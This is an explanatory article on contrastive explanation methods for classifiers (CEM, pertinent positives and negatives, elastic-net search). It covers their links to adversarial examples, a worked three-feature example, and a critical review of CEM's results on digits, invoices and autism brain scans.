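# Contrastive explanations of classifiers with CEM, CEM-MAF and flow-based counterfactuals

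## What a contrastive explanation says, and where the idea stood in 2017

A contrastive explanation of a classifier gives the reason an input received one label rather than another. A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs into "cat" or "dog", or loan applications into "grant" or "refuse". Many classifiers are neural networks with so many internal weights that reading them would not explain a label. A contrastive explanation instead finds a small change to the input that would alter the label.

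Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues introduced the Contrastive Explanations Method (CEM) in *Explanations based on the Missing* (2018). It searches for the smallest addition to an input that would change its label, and for the smallest part of the input that is enough to keep the label. Its successor, CEM-MAF, which Luss, Chen and colleagues presented in *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions* (2020), adds whole concepts, such as glasses or a smile, to colour photographs. Later authors ran the search in other models of realistic data, including normalizing flows. All of this work builds on ideas from philosophy and from research on fooling neural networks that were in place by about 2017.

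### Why this rather than that

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) surveyed more than 250 social science publications on how people explain things to each other. Its first finding is that people ask why event P happened instead of some event Q, rather than just why P happened. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, Miller calls P the fact and Q the foil. Speakers often leave the foil out, so the listener has to guess it. For example, "Because she was hot" is a good answer to "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" if the foil is leaving the door closed, but it is useless if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain both actions.

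Miller applies the point to classifiers with an imaginary program that sorts pictures of arthropods. Its spiders have eight legs, eight eyes and no wings, and its beetles have six legs, two eyes and two wings. When a user asks why the program labelled an image a spider rather than a beetle, "eight legs" is enough, and there is no need to mention the eyes or wings. A fly and a beetle both have six legs, so the answer there is the number of eyes (five against two). Lipton's Difference Condition for such cases is to cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. This is much less work than giving a full account of P. The foil has to be specific, though, since Lipton shows that answering "why P rather than not-P?" again requires listing all the causes of P.

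Some philosophers doubt that every why-question has a foil. Miller cites Van Bouwel and Weber, who hold that plain questions of fact typically come from curiosity and call for an unbroken causal chain, while contrastive questions typically arise when something unexpected happens. The disagreement makes little difference for a refused loan or a surprising diagnosis. The choice of foil is a harder problem for the methods. In Miller's account, the person asking has a foil in mind, even if they don't state it, but CEM uses whichever other class is closest to the input. A user may therefore get a correct answer about a class they hadn't considered.

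### Pertinent positives and pertinent negatives

Dhurandhar and colleagues took their two main terms, "pertinent positive" and "pertinent negative", from medicine and criminology. In their example, a patient has a cough, a cold and a fever, but no sputum or chills. The doctor will most likely diagnose flu rather than pneumonia, because the first three symptoms fit both illnesses but the absence of sputum and chills points to flu. The symptoms the patient has are the pertinent positives, and the missing sputum and chills are the pertinent negatives.

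A pertinent positive (PP) is a minimal part of the input that is enough on its own for the classifier to assign the same label. A pertinent negative (PN) is a minimal set of features that are absent from the input and would change the label if added.

The medical example fits these definitions imperfectly. If cough, cold and fever are also signs of pneumonia, they suffice for flu only when the patient has no other symptoms. CEM builds this condition into its test of a PP by keeping the chosen part of the input and blanking out the rest, including chills. The test therefore depends on what counts as blank. A blank symptom is obviously an absent one, but for a pixel somebody has to choose a base value that means "nothing there". Dhurandhar and colleagues choose black for handwritten digits on a black background.

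The base value also determines what counts as an addition. A PN may only add to the input, whereas a counterfactual is any nearby input with a different label, whether reached by adding, removing or both.

### Scores and the margin

Such a search requires a number that shows how close the label is to changing. A classifier computes a score for every class and picks the class with the highest score. In a neural network, the raw scores are called logits. A final step, the softmax, turns them into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. This keeps the classes in the same order, so it doesn't change the label.

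Write x0 for the input and t0 for the label the model gives it. For any altered input x, the margin is

margin(x) = score of t0 at x − highest score of any other class at x

If flu scores 4, pneumonia 2.5 and a common cold 1, the margin is 1.5. The label changes when the margin falls below zero. A search for a counterfactual or a PN lowers the margin while keeping the change to the input small, and the methods differ mainly in how they measure the size of that change.

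### Counterfactual explanations and the choice of distance

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) approached the problem from European data-protection law. They wanted an explanation that a bank could give a refused applicant without publishing its algorithm. In their example, the bank tells an applicant who earns £30,000 a year that an income of £45,000 would have got them the loan. They argue that such an explanation helps people understand a decision, contest it and see what they could change before they try again.

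In *REASONX*, State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) credit this work with bringing contrastive explanations into explainable AI. Wachter and colleagues themselves point to a related earlier method. In 2013, Martens and Provost looked for words whose removal from a document would stop a classifier from labelling a website "adult". Their procedure could only delete words, and it did not extend easily to continuous quantities such as income.

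Training a network means holding the data fixed and adjusting the weights until the predictions fit. Wachter and colleagues turn this round. They hold the weights fixed and adjust the input, by solving

minimise over x′, maximise over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x0, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's output for the altered input, y′ is the desired output, and d measures the distance from the original. λ sets the weight of the prediction relative to the distance. In practice they solve for x′, raise λ and solve again until the output is close enough to y′. Because the search can get stuck in a poor local solution, they start it from several random points and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

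The result depends heavily on d, which is usually a norm, a measure of the size of a change. The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes in all the features. The L2 norm is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and most methods use its square. For example, a change of 1 in a single feature has the same L1 norm as a change of 0.25 in each of four features, but the squared L2 norm falls from 1 to 0.25 when the change is spread out. A search under L2 therefore spreads small changes over all the features. If the margin responds roughly linearly to small changes, the smallest change under L1 is to alter only the feature that lowers the margin most per unit. People also find an explanation with one or two altered features much easier to read.

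Wachter and colleagues show the effect on a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, their score on the LSAT (the law-school entrance exam) and their race. They ask what would have to be different for a student to get an average prediction. Left to itself, the search gave race values such as 0.3 and −1.0, when the data allow only 0 (white) and 1 (black). So they ran it once with race fixed at each permitted value and kept the closer result. For one white student with a below-average prediction, the three distances they tried gave these answers:

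| | Grade average | LSAT score |
|---|---|---|
| The student's real data | 2.7 | 18.3 |
| Squared L2, raw units | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Squared L2, rescaled by each feature's spread | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| L1, rescaled by each feature's spread | 2.7 | 34.9 |

The five students in the example have real grade averages between 2.4 and 3.7, so 8.4 makes no sense. Rescaling fixed most of the problem because the search no longer treated one grade point as equal to one exam point. Switching to L1 fixed the rest, leaving the grade average unchanged for all five students. Five students and three features are only enough for a demonstration, though the result is what we would expect from the arithmetic.

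For the two black students in the example, the counterfactuals also changed their race to white, which is evidence that the network's score depends on race. The white students' counterfactuals did not change race, but Wachter and colleagues warn that this does not show that race is irrelevant to those students' scores, because a counterfactual reveals only some of the facts on which a decision depends.

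The method also treats features as independent, as if a person's age could change while the number of her pregnancies stayed the same. Its developers acknowledge this limit, but they judged a proper causal model too hard to build and to explain to a lay person. Partly for this reason, State and colleagues prefer the word "contrastive" to "counterfactual", which has a related but different meaning in the statistics of causation.

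### The same search as an attack

Security researchers had been solving almost the same problem for another purpose. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the early formulation by Szegedy and colleagues, which was to find the image nearest to the original in L2 distance that the classifier gives a chosen wrong label. This can be very hard to solve directly, so Szegedy and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of the distance and a classification loss, and searched for the best weight.

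Carlini and Wagner found that the choice of loss can make a large difference. Their attacks succeeded on every image against defensive distillation, a way of training networks that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. In one extreme case on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they fooled a network by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a change nobody can see.

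Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, took over Carlini and Wagner's loss. In the version that accepts any wrong label, it is the margin with a floor under it:

loss(x) = max(margin(x), −κ)

The loss falls as the margin falls, until some other class leads t0 by κ, and then stays flat. The confidence parameter κ sets how far past a tie the search must push the scores. At κ = 0, a tie is enough. The flat part is useful because a larger lead no longer lowers the loss, so the search then only reduces the size of the change.

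To this loss Chen and colleagues added both norms, a combination that statisticians call the elastic net:

minimise c · loss(x) + β · ‖x − x0‖₁ + ‖x − x0‖₂², with every pixel between 0 and 1

The constants c and β set the weights of the loss and the L1 norm. With β = 0, the method reduces to the Carlini-Wagner attack. The aim is to alter few pixels, and the L1 norm is a workable substitute for that count. After each gradient descent step on the rest of the objective, the algorithm resets every pixel within β of its original value to that value and moves every other pixel back towards its original value by β. As a result, only the pixels that the loss keeps pushing away from their original values stay changed.

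Pin-Yu Chen, the first author of *EAD*, is also an author of CEM, which keeps most of this objective. CEM restricts the search to additions for a PN and to parts of the original for a PP, and it can add a term for realism.

### Realistic inputs

*EAD* opens with a photograph of an ostrich and three altered copies that still look like the ostrich, but that a well-known image classifier labels "safe", "shoe shop" and "vacuum". The copies are useless as explanations because they don't show what in the picture made the network classify it as a bird. Yet Wachter and colleagues called finding the smallest change that alters the label "a counterfactual by a different name". They suspected that such images lie slightly outside the space of real images, and concluded that whether a counterfactual comes from a possible world matters at least as much as how close it is to the original. They thought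 counterfactuals could not yet reliably explain classifications of photographs and similar data.

The data manifold is the region of input space where realistic examples lie. Nearly all possible grids of pixels look like static, and only a tiny fraction look like real photographs. Nobody can write down a formula for this region, so the methods learn it from data. CEM can use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input into a short code and rebuilds the input from that code. A good autoencoder rebuilds inputs like those it was trained on well and other inputs badly, so the error roughly measures how unusual an input is.

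Generative models can also produce new examples from a latent code, the vector that represents an example inside the model. A variational autoencoder (VAE) is an autoencoder whose codes follow a simple known distribution, so one can draw a code at random and decode it. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator that turns random codes into examples and a second network that learns to tell them from real data, and the two networks are trained against each other. A normalizing flow is invertible, so every input has exactly one latent code, and the model gives the input's exact probability density. A VAE gives only a bound on this density, and a GAN doesn't give one. Luss and colleagues use a GAN for faces and a VAE for skin lesions.

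MAF in CEM-MAF stands for monotonic attribute functions, whose values are higher when more of a named concept is present in the image. The abbreviation is easy to confuse with masked autoregressive flow, a kind of normalizing flow that *Masked Autoregressive Flow for Density Estimation* (Papamakarios, Pavlakou and Murray, 2017) also calls MAF.

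## How CEM searches for pertinent negatives and positives (2018)

CEM explains a label by searching separately for a pertinent negative (PN) and a pertinent positive (PP). Both searches build on the elastic-net attack, but Dhurandhar and colleagues point out that the PP search is meant to keep the label rather than change it, as an attack is.

### The objective for a pertinent negative

Write δ for the change to the input, so that the altered input is x0 + δ. CEM finds a PN by solving

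minimise over δ: c · max(margin(x0 + δ), −κ) + β · ‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ · ‖x0 + δ − AE(x0 + δ)‖₂²

where δ may only add to x0, and AE(x) is the autoencoder's reconstruction of x.

The first term is the loss from the elastic-net attack, and κ is again the lead that some other class must reach. That class is the one that scores highest at the current δ, so it can change during the search. Chen and colleagues mostly used a version of this loss that targets one chosen class, which would let a user pick the foil. CEM uses the version that accepts any other class.

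The scores in the margin can be logits or probabilities, and the same κ means different things on each scale. In *Contrastive Explanations Method (CEM) applied to Iris dataset*, a tutorial for the open-source explanation library Alibi, a model gives a flower a 54% probability of being one species and 45% of being another. With κ = 0.2, the search must find a change that puts some other species 20 percentage points ahead of the first. If the scores are logits, a lead of 0.9 makes the new class about 2.5 times as probable as the old one.

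The second and third terms form the elastic net. Both favor small changes, but only the L1 norm produces sparsity. The squared L2 norm rises at a rate of 2δᵢ as feature i changes, so a tiny change adds almost nothing to the objective, while the L1 term adds β per unit however small the change is. A feature therefore stays exactly as it was unless changing it lowers the other terms by more than β per unit.

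Only the fourth term measures realism. Dhurandhar and colleagues set γ to 100 when they use an accurate autoencoder and to 0 when they don't have one.

The add-only constraint has no weight, so the search can't trade it off against the other terms. In the simplest case, where every feature has base value 0, it requires each δᵢ to lie between 0 and 1. The search can therefore also raise a feature that is already present, such as by brightening a half-lit pixel. This means "absent" includes the missing part of a feature's value.

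Sometimes the constraint leaves no solution. If every feature counts in favour of t0, adding more only raises the margin, so only removing features can change the label. Dhurandhar and colleagues say one can almost always find a PN and a PP, but they don't prove it.

### The objective for a pertinent positive

For a PP, δ is the part of the input that stays, and the classifier receives only δ:

minimise over δ: c · max(−margin(δ), −κ) + β · ‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ · ‖δ − AE(δ)‖₂²

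The minus sign in front of the margin reverses the goal, so the loss is now lowest when t0 leads every other class by at least κ. Each feature of δ must lie between the base value and its value in x0, so the search can drop a pixel, keep it whole, or keep it at, for example, a quarter of its brightness.

In the PN objective, the elastic net keeps the altered input close to x0. In the PP objective, the same term measures how much of the input remains, so it pulls δ towards a blank input, and a good PP may be very far from x0. The autoencoder term also applies to δ alone. An autoencoder trained on complete digits will tend to rebuild a complete digit better than a fragment, so this term works against keeping the PP small.

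### An example with three features

Take the input x0 = (0.8, 0, 0), where each feature lies between 0 and 1 and 0 means "nothing there". Suppose that

margin(x) = x1 − 2·x2 − x3

The margin at x0 is 0.8. The first feature supports the label and the other two count against it, with x2 counting twice as much as x3. With κ = 0 and no autoencoder, a PN must bring the margin down to 0 through additions alone. Raising x1 would only increase the margin, so the PN has to satisfy 2·δ2 + δ3 = 0.8.

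With the L2 term alone, the smallest such change is (0, 0.32, 0.16). At δ2 = 0.32, the squared L2 norm rises at a rate of 0.64 per unit of x2, and a unit of x2 lowers the margin by 2, so the norm rises by 0.32 for each unit the margin falls. At δ3 = 0.16, the rate through x3 is also 0.32. If one feature had a lower rate, shifting some of the change to it would reduce the squared norm.

The L1 norm adds β to the penalty per unit of change in a feature. Per unit of margin, this is β/2 for x2 and β for x3, so the norm shifts the change towards x2. At β = 0.1, the PN is (0, 0.33, 0.14), and lowering the margin through either feature raises the total penalty at a rate of 0.38 per unit. When β is 0.8 or more, only x2 changes, by 0.4.

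| Terms and constraint | Smallest change | L1 norm | Squared L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 only, additions only | (0, 0.32, 0.16) | 0.48 | 0.128 |
| L2 and L1 with β = 0.1, additions only | (0, 0.33, 0.14) | 0.47 | 0.129 |
| L2 and L1 with β = 0.8 or more, additions only | (0, 0.4, 0) | 0.40 | 0.160 |
| L2 only, removal allowed | (−0.133, 0.267, 0.133) | 0.53 | 0.107 |

The last row is the nearest counterfactual in L2 distance. It subtracts a little from x1 as well as adding to x2 and x3, and its squared length is 0.107, compared with 0.128 for the PN. The PN is longer because it can only use absent features. At β = 0.8 or more, this difference disappears in this example, because changing x2 alone is the best solution whether or not the search may remove anything.

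The weight c determines whether the search reaches a PN. Each unit of margin adds c to the objective, so the search lowers the margin only while each unit of reduction adds less than c to the rest of the objective. With β = 0.1 and c = 0.1, the search raises x2 by 0.05 and then stops, with the margin still at 0.7. At c = 1, it goes all the way to (0, 0.33, 0.14). Any c above 0.38 gives the same minimum, because the loss is flat once the margin reaches 0.

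A larger κ moves the PN further past the tie. At κ = 0.2, with β = 0.1 and c = 1, the PN becomes (0, 0.41, 0.18).

κ matters even more for the PP. Only x1 is present in the input, so the PP can only keep some amount of x1, and the margin equals that amount. A blank input gives a tie, so at κ = 0 the loss is already 0 when the PP keeps nothing. The elastic net then shrinks the PP to (0, 0, 0), which explains nothing. At κ = 0.2 and c = 1, the PP keeps x1 = 0.2. κ alone determines this value, so an input with x1 = 0.5 would have the same PP.

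Whether a PP is empty at κ = 0 depends on how the classifier treats the blank input. *CEM MNIST.ipynb*, a notebook for IBM's AI Explainability 360 toolkit, logs a search on a handwritten 3. With nothing kept, the network's score was −0.10 for a 3 and 1.04 for the highest-scoring other digit, so the PP of that 3 has to contain something. An empty PP would pass the test at κ = 0 for whichever digit the network assigns to the blank input.

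### The solver

The L1 norm has a kink at zero, where its slope jumps from −β to β, and ordinary gradient descent rarely lands exactly on the kink. CEM instead uses a projected version of the fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (FISTA), which Beck and Teboulle published in 2009. Starting from δ = 0, it repeats four steps:

1. Take a gradient step of size α on every term except the L1 norm.
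2. Apply soft thresholding, as in the elastic-net attack: reset changes of up to β and shrink the rest by β.
3. Project the result onto the allowed set. For a PN with δᵢ between 0 and 1, this turns negative values into 0 and values above 1 into 1.
4. Move a little further in the direction of the latest change, project again, and compute the next gradient at that point.

The extra movement in step 4, called momentum, speeds up the descent. After update k + 1, it equals k/(k + 3) times the difference between the last two values of δ, so it is zero after the first update and approaches the full difference as k increases.

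Chen and colleagues had compared this kind of solver with Carlini and Wagner's method for keeping pixels in range, which rewrites each pixel as a smooth function of an unrestricted variable. On handwritten digits, raising β from 0 to 0.01 cut the average L1 distance from 22.6 to 13.6 with FISTA, but only from 22.5 to 22.3 with Carlini and Wagner's method. The average L2 distance with FISTA rose from 1.95 to 2.40, so the gain in sparsity came with a loss of proximity, as in the three-feature example.

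CEM runs 1,000 iterations for each value of c, with a step size α that starts at 0.01 and shrinks during the search. In the Alibi library's implementation, shown in Seldon's *Source code for alibi.explainers.cem*, α falls to zero over those iterations. This implementation extends the code that Dhurandhar and colleagues released, according to the library's documentation page, Seldon's *CEM*.

The thresholding step is stronger than the objective implies. The standard algorithm sets the threshold to αβ, the step size times the L1 weight, so that shrinkage scales with the gradient step. Dhurandhar and colleagues use a threshold of β, as does Seldon's code. The step comes from *EAD*, where Chen and colleagues' derivation leaves α out of the threshold. With α = 0.01, a threshold of β = 0.1 acts like an L1 weight of 10 in the objective, and this effective weight grows as α shrinks.

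In the three-feature example, the printed solver would stay at zero at c = 1. The first gradient step raises x2 by 0.02 and x3 by 0.01, and thresholding resets both to zero. At c = 10, the first step raises x2 by 0.2 and x3 by 0.1, and thresholding reduces these changes to 0.1 and zero. The printed solver would therefore find a PN that changes only x2, even though the exact minimum at β = 0.1 changes both. The values in the table are exact minima of the objective.

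This makes β hard to interpret, because halving the initial step size also doubles the effective penalty on each changed feature. Chen and colleagues saw a related problem on small colour photographs. When they selected results by L1 distance, the average distance rose from 5.2 at β = 0.005 to 6.6 at β = 0.05, and they attributed such increases to excessive shrinking and thresholding. CEM sets β to 0.1, though on different data.

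### Which changes count as successful

A search produces 1,000 candidates for each c. Dhurandhar and colleagues say they choose the candidate with the smallest β · ‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² among those whose loss equals 0.

The test works at κ = 0, because the loss is 0 whenever the margin is 0 or less. For any larger κ, a candidate that reaches the required lead has a printed loss of −κ and fails the test, while an exact tie has a loss of 0 and passes. The paper's supplement gives values for β, γ and c but not for κ.

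The code fixes this by adding κ to the loss. For a PN, Seldon's implementation uses

max(0, margin(x0 + δ) + κ)

Adding a constant changes neither the gradient nor the location of the minimum, but a loss of 0 now means another class leads by at least κ. The log in *CEM MNIST.ipynb* fits this version too. The unchanged digit scored 19.397 as a 3 and 14.443 as a 5. With c = 10 and κ = 0.9, the logged loss was 58.54, which is 10 × (19.397 − 14.443 + 0.9).

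Seldon's code uses the predicted label to test whether a PN or PP succeeds. For a PN, it adds κ to the score of t0 and checks that t0 no longer has the highest score. For a PP, it subtracts κ and checks that t0 still has the highest score. At κ = 0, the exact PN in the three-feature example gives a tie, so whether it passes depends on which of the two equal scores the program picks. A small positive κ avoids this problem.

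The lead in the final output can be smaller than the lead required during the search. In the IBM notebook, the finished PN changed the classification from 3 to 5 by a lead of only 0.30, although κ, the required lead, was 0.9. The notebook also has a setting that removes changes of 0.05 or less, which probably explains the difference.

CEM leaves out the autoencoder term when it chooses among successful candidates. Realism affects the search, but the final choice favors a smaller change over a more realistic one. This omission could matter because the autoencoder term can be much larger than the elastic net. With γ = 100 in the IBM notebook, it made up 2,679 of the total of 2,737 for the unchanged digit. Most of that is a fixed error from reconstructing the digit, so the change in each term is a better guide. In the round with c = 100, the autoencoder term fell by 163 between the first logged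 iteration and iteration 500, while the elastic net fell by 12.

### Choosing c

If c is too small, the search finds no PN, and the right size depends on the network and the input. CEM therefore runs the whole search nine times. It starts at c = 0.1 and multiplies c by 10 after a round that finds nothing. After a success, it lowers c. Dhurandhar and colleagues describe this step only as averaging with the current value, but Seldon's code shows that once any round has succeeded, the next c is halfway between the largest value that failed and the smallest that worked.

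With exact minima, the search in the three-feature example would go through c = 0.1 (failure), 1 (success), 0.55 (success) and 0.325 (failure), closing in on 0.38. Every successful round would return the same PN, so the search could stop after the second round.

The extra rounds are useful when the solver takes finite steps through a real network. The IBM notebook started at c = 10, and its log shows that the image was still unchanged at iteration 500. At c = 100, the first step went much too far and put the 5 ahead of the 3 by 20 points. The solver had only partly undone this by iteration 500, when the change still had an L1 norm of 10.1. In the next round, at c = 55, the L1 norm was 2.1 at the same iteration. The remaining rounds tried 32.5 and then values between 21 and 27. A lower c makes the first steps shorter, which leaves less unnecessary change for the elastic net to remove.

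Nine rounds of 1,000 iterations take 9,000 gradient steps for a PN and another 9,000 for a PP. These gradients normally require access to the network's weights, although Dhurandhar and colleagues describe CEM as a way to explain black-box classifiers. Seldon's version can also estimate the gradients from predictions alone, by moving each feature slightly up and down and measuring how the output changes. This takes two predictions per feature, or 1,568 predictions per gradient for a digit of 28 by 28 pixels.

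### Why the result may not be the smallest change

The objective in the three-feature example is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. If no small step from a point on a convex function leads lower, that point is the lowest overall. FISTA's convergence guarantee depends on convexity.

The example is convex because its margin is linear. A neural network's margin is nonlinear, and the autoencoder adds a second network to the objective, so there can be many local minima. The solver may settle in one while a smaller PN lies in another. Wachter and colleagues dealt with this by starting from several random points. CEM's nine rounds vary c, but in Seldon's code each round starts again from δ = 0. The result is the smallest successful change the solver visited. Methods that can prove minimality came later.

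The search can also miss a PN that exists. Suppose two features are both 0 and the margin is 0.5 − x2·x3. Raising both to 0.71 would change the label. But at zero, raising only one feature leaves the product unchanged, so the gradient of the loss is zero and the solver never moves. Multiplying c by 10 still leaves the gradient at zero. A failed search is therefore not evidence that the label would survive every addition.

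## What CEM found on digits, invoices and brain scans (2018)

Dhurandhar and colleagues tried CEM on handwritten digits, a company's invoices and brain scans. They used an autoencoder only for the digits. They had too few brain scans to train one, and they considered any combination of invoice features plausible, so the invoices didn't need a realism term.

### Handwritten digits

The digits come from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images. The classifier, a convolutional network trained on 60,000 of them, labelled 99.4% of the test images correctly. In three examples, the PN was roughly the change a person would make with a pen. A short horizontal line at the top changed the label of a 3 to 5, a horizontal line changed a 4 to a 9, and extra pixels changed a 0 to an 8.

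The PPs were harder to read. For one image of a 2, the search without the autoencoder kept only a small part of the tail, while the search with it kept a much thicker tail and more of the curve. In general, the PPs found with the autoencoder contained all the pixels of those found without it, plus others. Dhurandhar and colleagues found the larger PPs easier to interpret and note that the classifier was equally confident in both.

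That equal confidence is a problem for the larger PPs, because a PP is supposed to be minimal. If a small piece of the tail is enough for the network to classify the image as a 2, the extra pixels added by the autoencoder term are unnecessary. The larger PP looks more like a person's idea of a 2 but is less informative about the network. The autoencoder also made the strokes in the PNs thicker. This is easier to defend, because a clear stroke is less likely to be an invisible change of the sort an attack produces.

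In the reviews that NeurIPS (2018) published with the paper, one reviewer called the claims about the autoencoder subjective and asked for a test with several people. The reviewer also found the PPs much harder to interpret than the PNs, and pointed out that nothing in the method requires the chosen parts to be meaningful.

The paper compares CEM with two established methods. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards through the network and divides the score for a class among the input pixels. LIME hides groups of pixels and fits a simple linear model to the changes in the score. Both can mark pixels that count against the label, but only pixels already in the image, unlike a PN. Neither method marked the line that separates the 3 from the 5. The comparison shows only individual digits, with no score over the test set. Another reviewer objected that earlier methods had already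 highlighted evidence from absent features.

### Invoices

The invoices came from a large corporation with tens of thousands of vendors in 150 countries. The team that approves invoices labeled them as low, medium or high risk. A three-layer network trained on this data predicted the correct risk level for 91.6% of invoices in cross-validation. Its inputs describe events that raise or lower the risk, such as a vendor appearing on a US government list of forbidden parties.

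One invoice that the network rated as medium risk had three such events. The vendor was in the company's register, the goods were on a list of risky commodities, and the vendor was based in a high-risk country. The PP was the registration and the risky commodity. It doesn't include the country, so the network still rates the invoice as medium risk when the vendor is no longer in a high-risk country. The PN was the forbidden parties list. The explanation is that the invoice is medium risk because a registered vendor is selling a risky commodity and is not on the forbidden list. The expert agreed that registration kept the risk manageable, and added that the company would certainly block an invoice from a vendor on the forbidden list.

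Dhurandhar and colleagues point out that the search could have moved this invoice to low or high risk, and that high risk was closer. However, the search compared only additions. It could not remove the risky commodity or the country, so it could reach low risk only by adding something reassuring, such as a DUNS number (a business identifier issued by Dun & Bradstreet). An employee who wants to know what would make the invoice low risk gets no answer. The PN for a high-risk invoice was more useful in this respect, since it consisted of registration and a DUNS number, which a vendor could try to obtain.

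To evaluate the explanations, Dhurandhar and colleagues randomly chose 15 invoices from each risk level and asked experts whether the highlighted features were suitable reasons for the classification. LIME and LRP don't produce pertinent positives, so the researchers used the features those methods marked as positively relevant instead.

| Method | PPs accepted | PNs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| CEM | 90.3% | 94.7% |
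| LRP | 88.2% | not available |
| LIME | 86.6% | not available |

On 45 invoices, CEM's lead over LRP is about one invoice, and its lead over LIME is less than two. With so few invoices, a share near 90% has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points, so both leads could easily be due to chance. The percentages also don't correspond to whole invoices (90.3% of 45 is 40.6). They may be averages over several experts, but the paper doesn't give the number of experts.

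A NeurIPS reviewer remarked that "the experts like everything that the algorithm shows" and wondered whether they were good at judging risk. A control with randomly chosen events would have helped test this. The three invoices described in the paper have three or four events each, and their PPs contain two or three of those events. Nearly all the events are relevant to risk, so a random selection might often look sensible too.

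The experts' approval is evidence about the network, because every PP and PN has already passed a test on the classifier. When the experts accept a PN, their judgment that adding those events would change the risk level matches the classifier's output. Explanations from LIME and LRP aren't guaranteed to pass such a test. But the data is private, so other researchers can't repeat the experiment.

### Brain scans

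The scans come from the Autism Brain Imaging Data Exchange (ABIDE), a public collection from many laboratories. Dhurandhar and colleagues used 147 people with a diagnosis of autism and 146 without, all right-handed males, with an average age of 16.5. Each person was scanned with functional MRI while doing no task. The researchers divided the brain into 200 regions and computed how strongly the activity of each pair of regions rose and fell together, keeping only positive correlations. This gives 19,900 distinct connections per person, about 68 times the number of people in the study.

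They trained a single-layer network on these connections and tested it by leaving out one person at a time. It classified 61.17% of people correctly. Always answering "autistic" would have been right for 50.2%, so the network had learned something, but it still misclassified nearly four people in ten.

Dhurandhar and colleagues say that this accuracy matches the state of the art and cite three studies, two of which support the claim. In *Autism Classification Using Brain Functional Connectivity Dynamics and Machine Learning* (2017), Tejwani, Liska and colleagues used the same numbers of people from the same four sites. Their four classifiers were right for 59% to 61% of people when given the variability of each region's connections over time. Nielsen and colleagues reached 60% on 964 people, which a commentary, *Brain connectivity in autism*, described as "disappointingly hovering just above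 chance". According to *ASD-DiagNet*, a later paper on the same collection, Heinsfeld and colleagues reached 70% on 1,035 people in the third study, but their average fell to 52% when they treated each site separately.

Dhurandhar and colleagues examined the explanations for ten people picked at random, five whom the classifier had classed as autistic and five as typical. They sorted the connections in each PP and PN by brain network, a group of regions that tend to be active together. In four of the five people classed as autistic, the PPs mostly involved the visual network, with a share above 0.26. In all five, the PNs mostly involved the default mode network, which is most active when a person is at rest, with a share above 0.42. The pattern was reversed in the people classed as typical. With LRP, they found the visual network in only two of the five people classed as autistic, and they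 took this as a sign that CEM was more robust. They concluded that the results suggest overly strong connections in the visual network in autism and overly weak ones in the default mode network, in line with earlier studies.

The reversal is weaker evidence than it looks. If "single-layer" means the network has no hidden layer, its margin is linear, as in the three-feature example above, and each connection has one fixed weight for or against autism. The connections that count most strongly against autism then supply the PNs of a person classified as autistic and the PPs of a person classified as typical. The same weights also guide the search in every person, so it tends to pick the same connections each time, which would largely explain the agreement among the five people.

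The network's labels for these ten people may also not match their diagnoses. CEM explains the label that the network gave, whether or not it is correct. If the network was as accurate on these ten as in the leave-one-out test, about four of the labels were wrong. The paper doesn't report how many of the ten labels matched the diagnosis.

A more accurate classifier would reduce this problem but not remove it, because a model can rely on a feature that is unrelated to what it predicts. *Explainable AI needs formalization* gives the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model has to correct for age. A feature that plays the role of age here is called a suppressor variable. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* sets out the arithmetic. In the simplest case, one feature is signal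 plus noise and another is the noise alone. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal perfectly, although the second feature on its own contains no information about it.

For the blood pressure model, CEM could give a higher age as the PN for a diagnosis, since the same reading would be normal in an older patient. This would explain the model correctly, but it would be wrong to conclude that being young contributes to the disease. A brain connection could likewise get weight in a model without contributing to the condition, for example if it reflects head movement or differences between scanners.

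Tejwani and colleagues found that a classifier's performance can vary greatly between sites. They trained a classifier on all the sites but one and tested it on the one left out. Its accuracy was always between 62% and 65%, but it recognised 83.3% of the autistic people at one site and only 34.8% at another. Dhurandhar and colleagues left out one person at a time, which doesn't reveal this problem because other people from the same scanner remain in the training data.

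Agreement with earlier studies adds little support for CEM's explanations, because those studies disagree with each other. *Generalizability and reproducibility of functional connectivity in autism* (King, Prigge and colleagues, 2019) compared several kinds of analysis on ABIDE and found that none gave reproducible results across sites and samples. It reports inconsistent findings even on whether connections in autism are too strong or too weak, so almost any pattern would match some earlier result. A later study of 1,824 people, *Multiscale heterogeneity of atypical functional connectivity in autism*, found no single connection that was extremely unusual in more than 4% of either group. Across whole networks, it found weaker connections in sensorimotor and attention regions and stronger ones between the frontoparietal and default mode networks, which differs from the pattern in CEM's explanations.

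Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest that PPs and PNs could help reduce errors in diagnosis, but they didn't test this. They also suggest using CEM to find biases in a model, which seems a better fit because the explanation only has to be right about the classifier. The survey *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* similarly recommends current explanation methods for debugging and warns that they may be unreliable for justifying decisions about individuals.

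### What "100% effective" means

The paper's only quantitative test across all three datasets was to feed the PPs and PNs back into the classifiers. Every PP kept the original label, and every PN changed it when added to the input. Dhurandhar and colleagues call the PPs and PNs "100% effective" and conclude that users can trust the approach to produce highly informative explanations.

The search guarantees this result because it keeps only candidates that pass the same test. Retesting them can reveal a programming error, but it can't show that an explanation is good. A NeurIPS reviewer similarly noted that "some deterministic behavior is expected" when PPs and PNs go back into the network.

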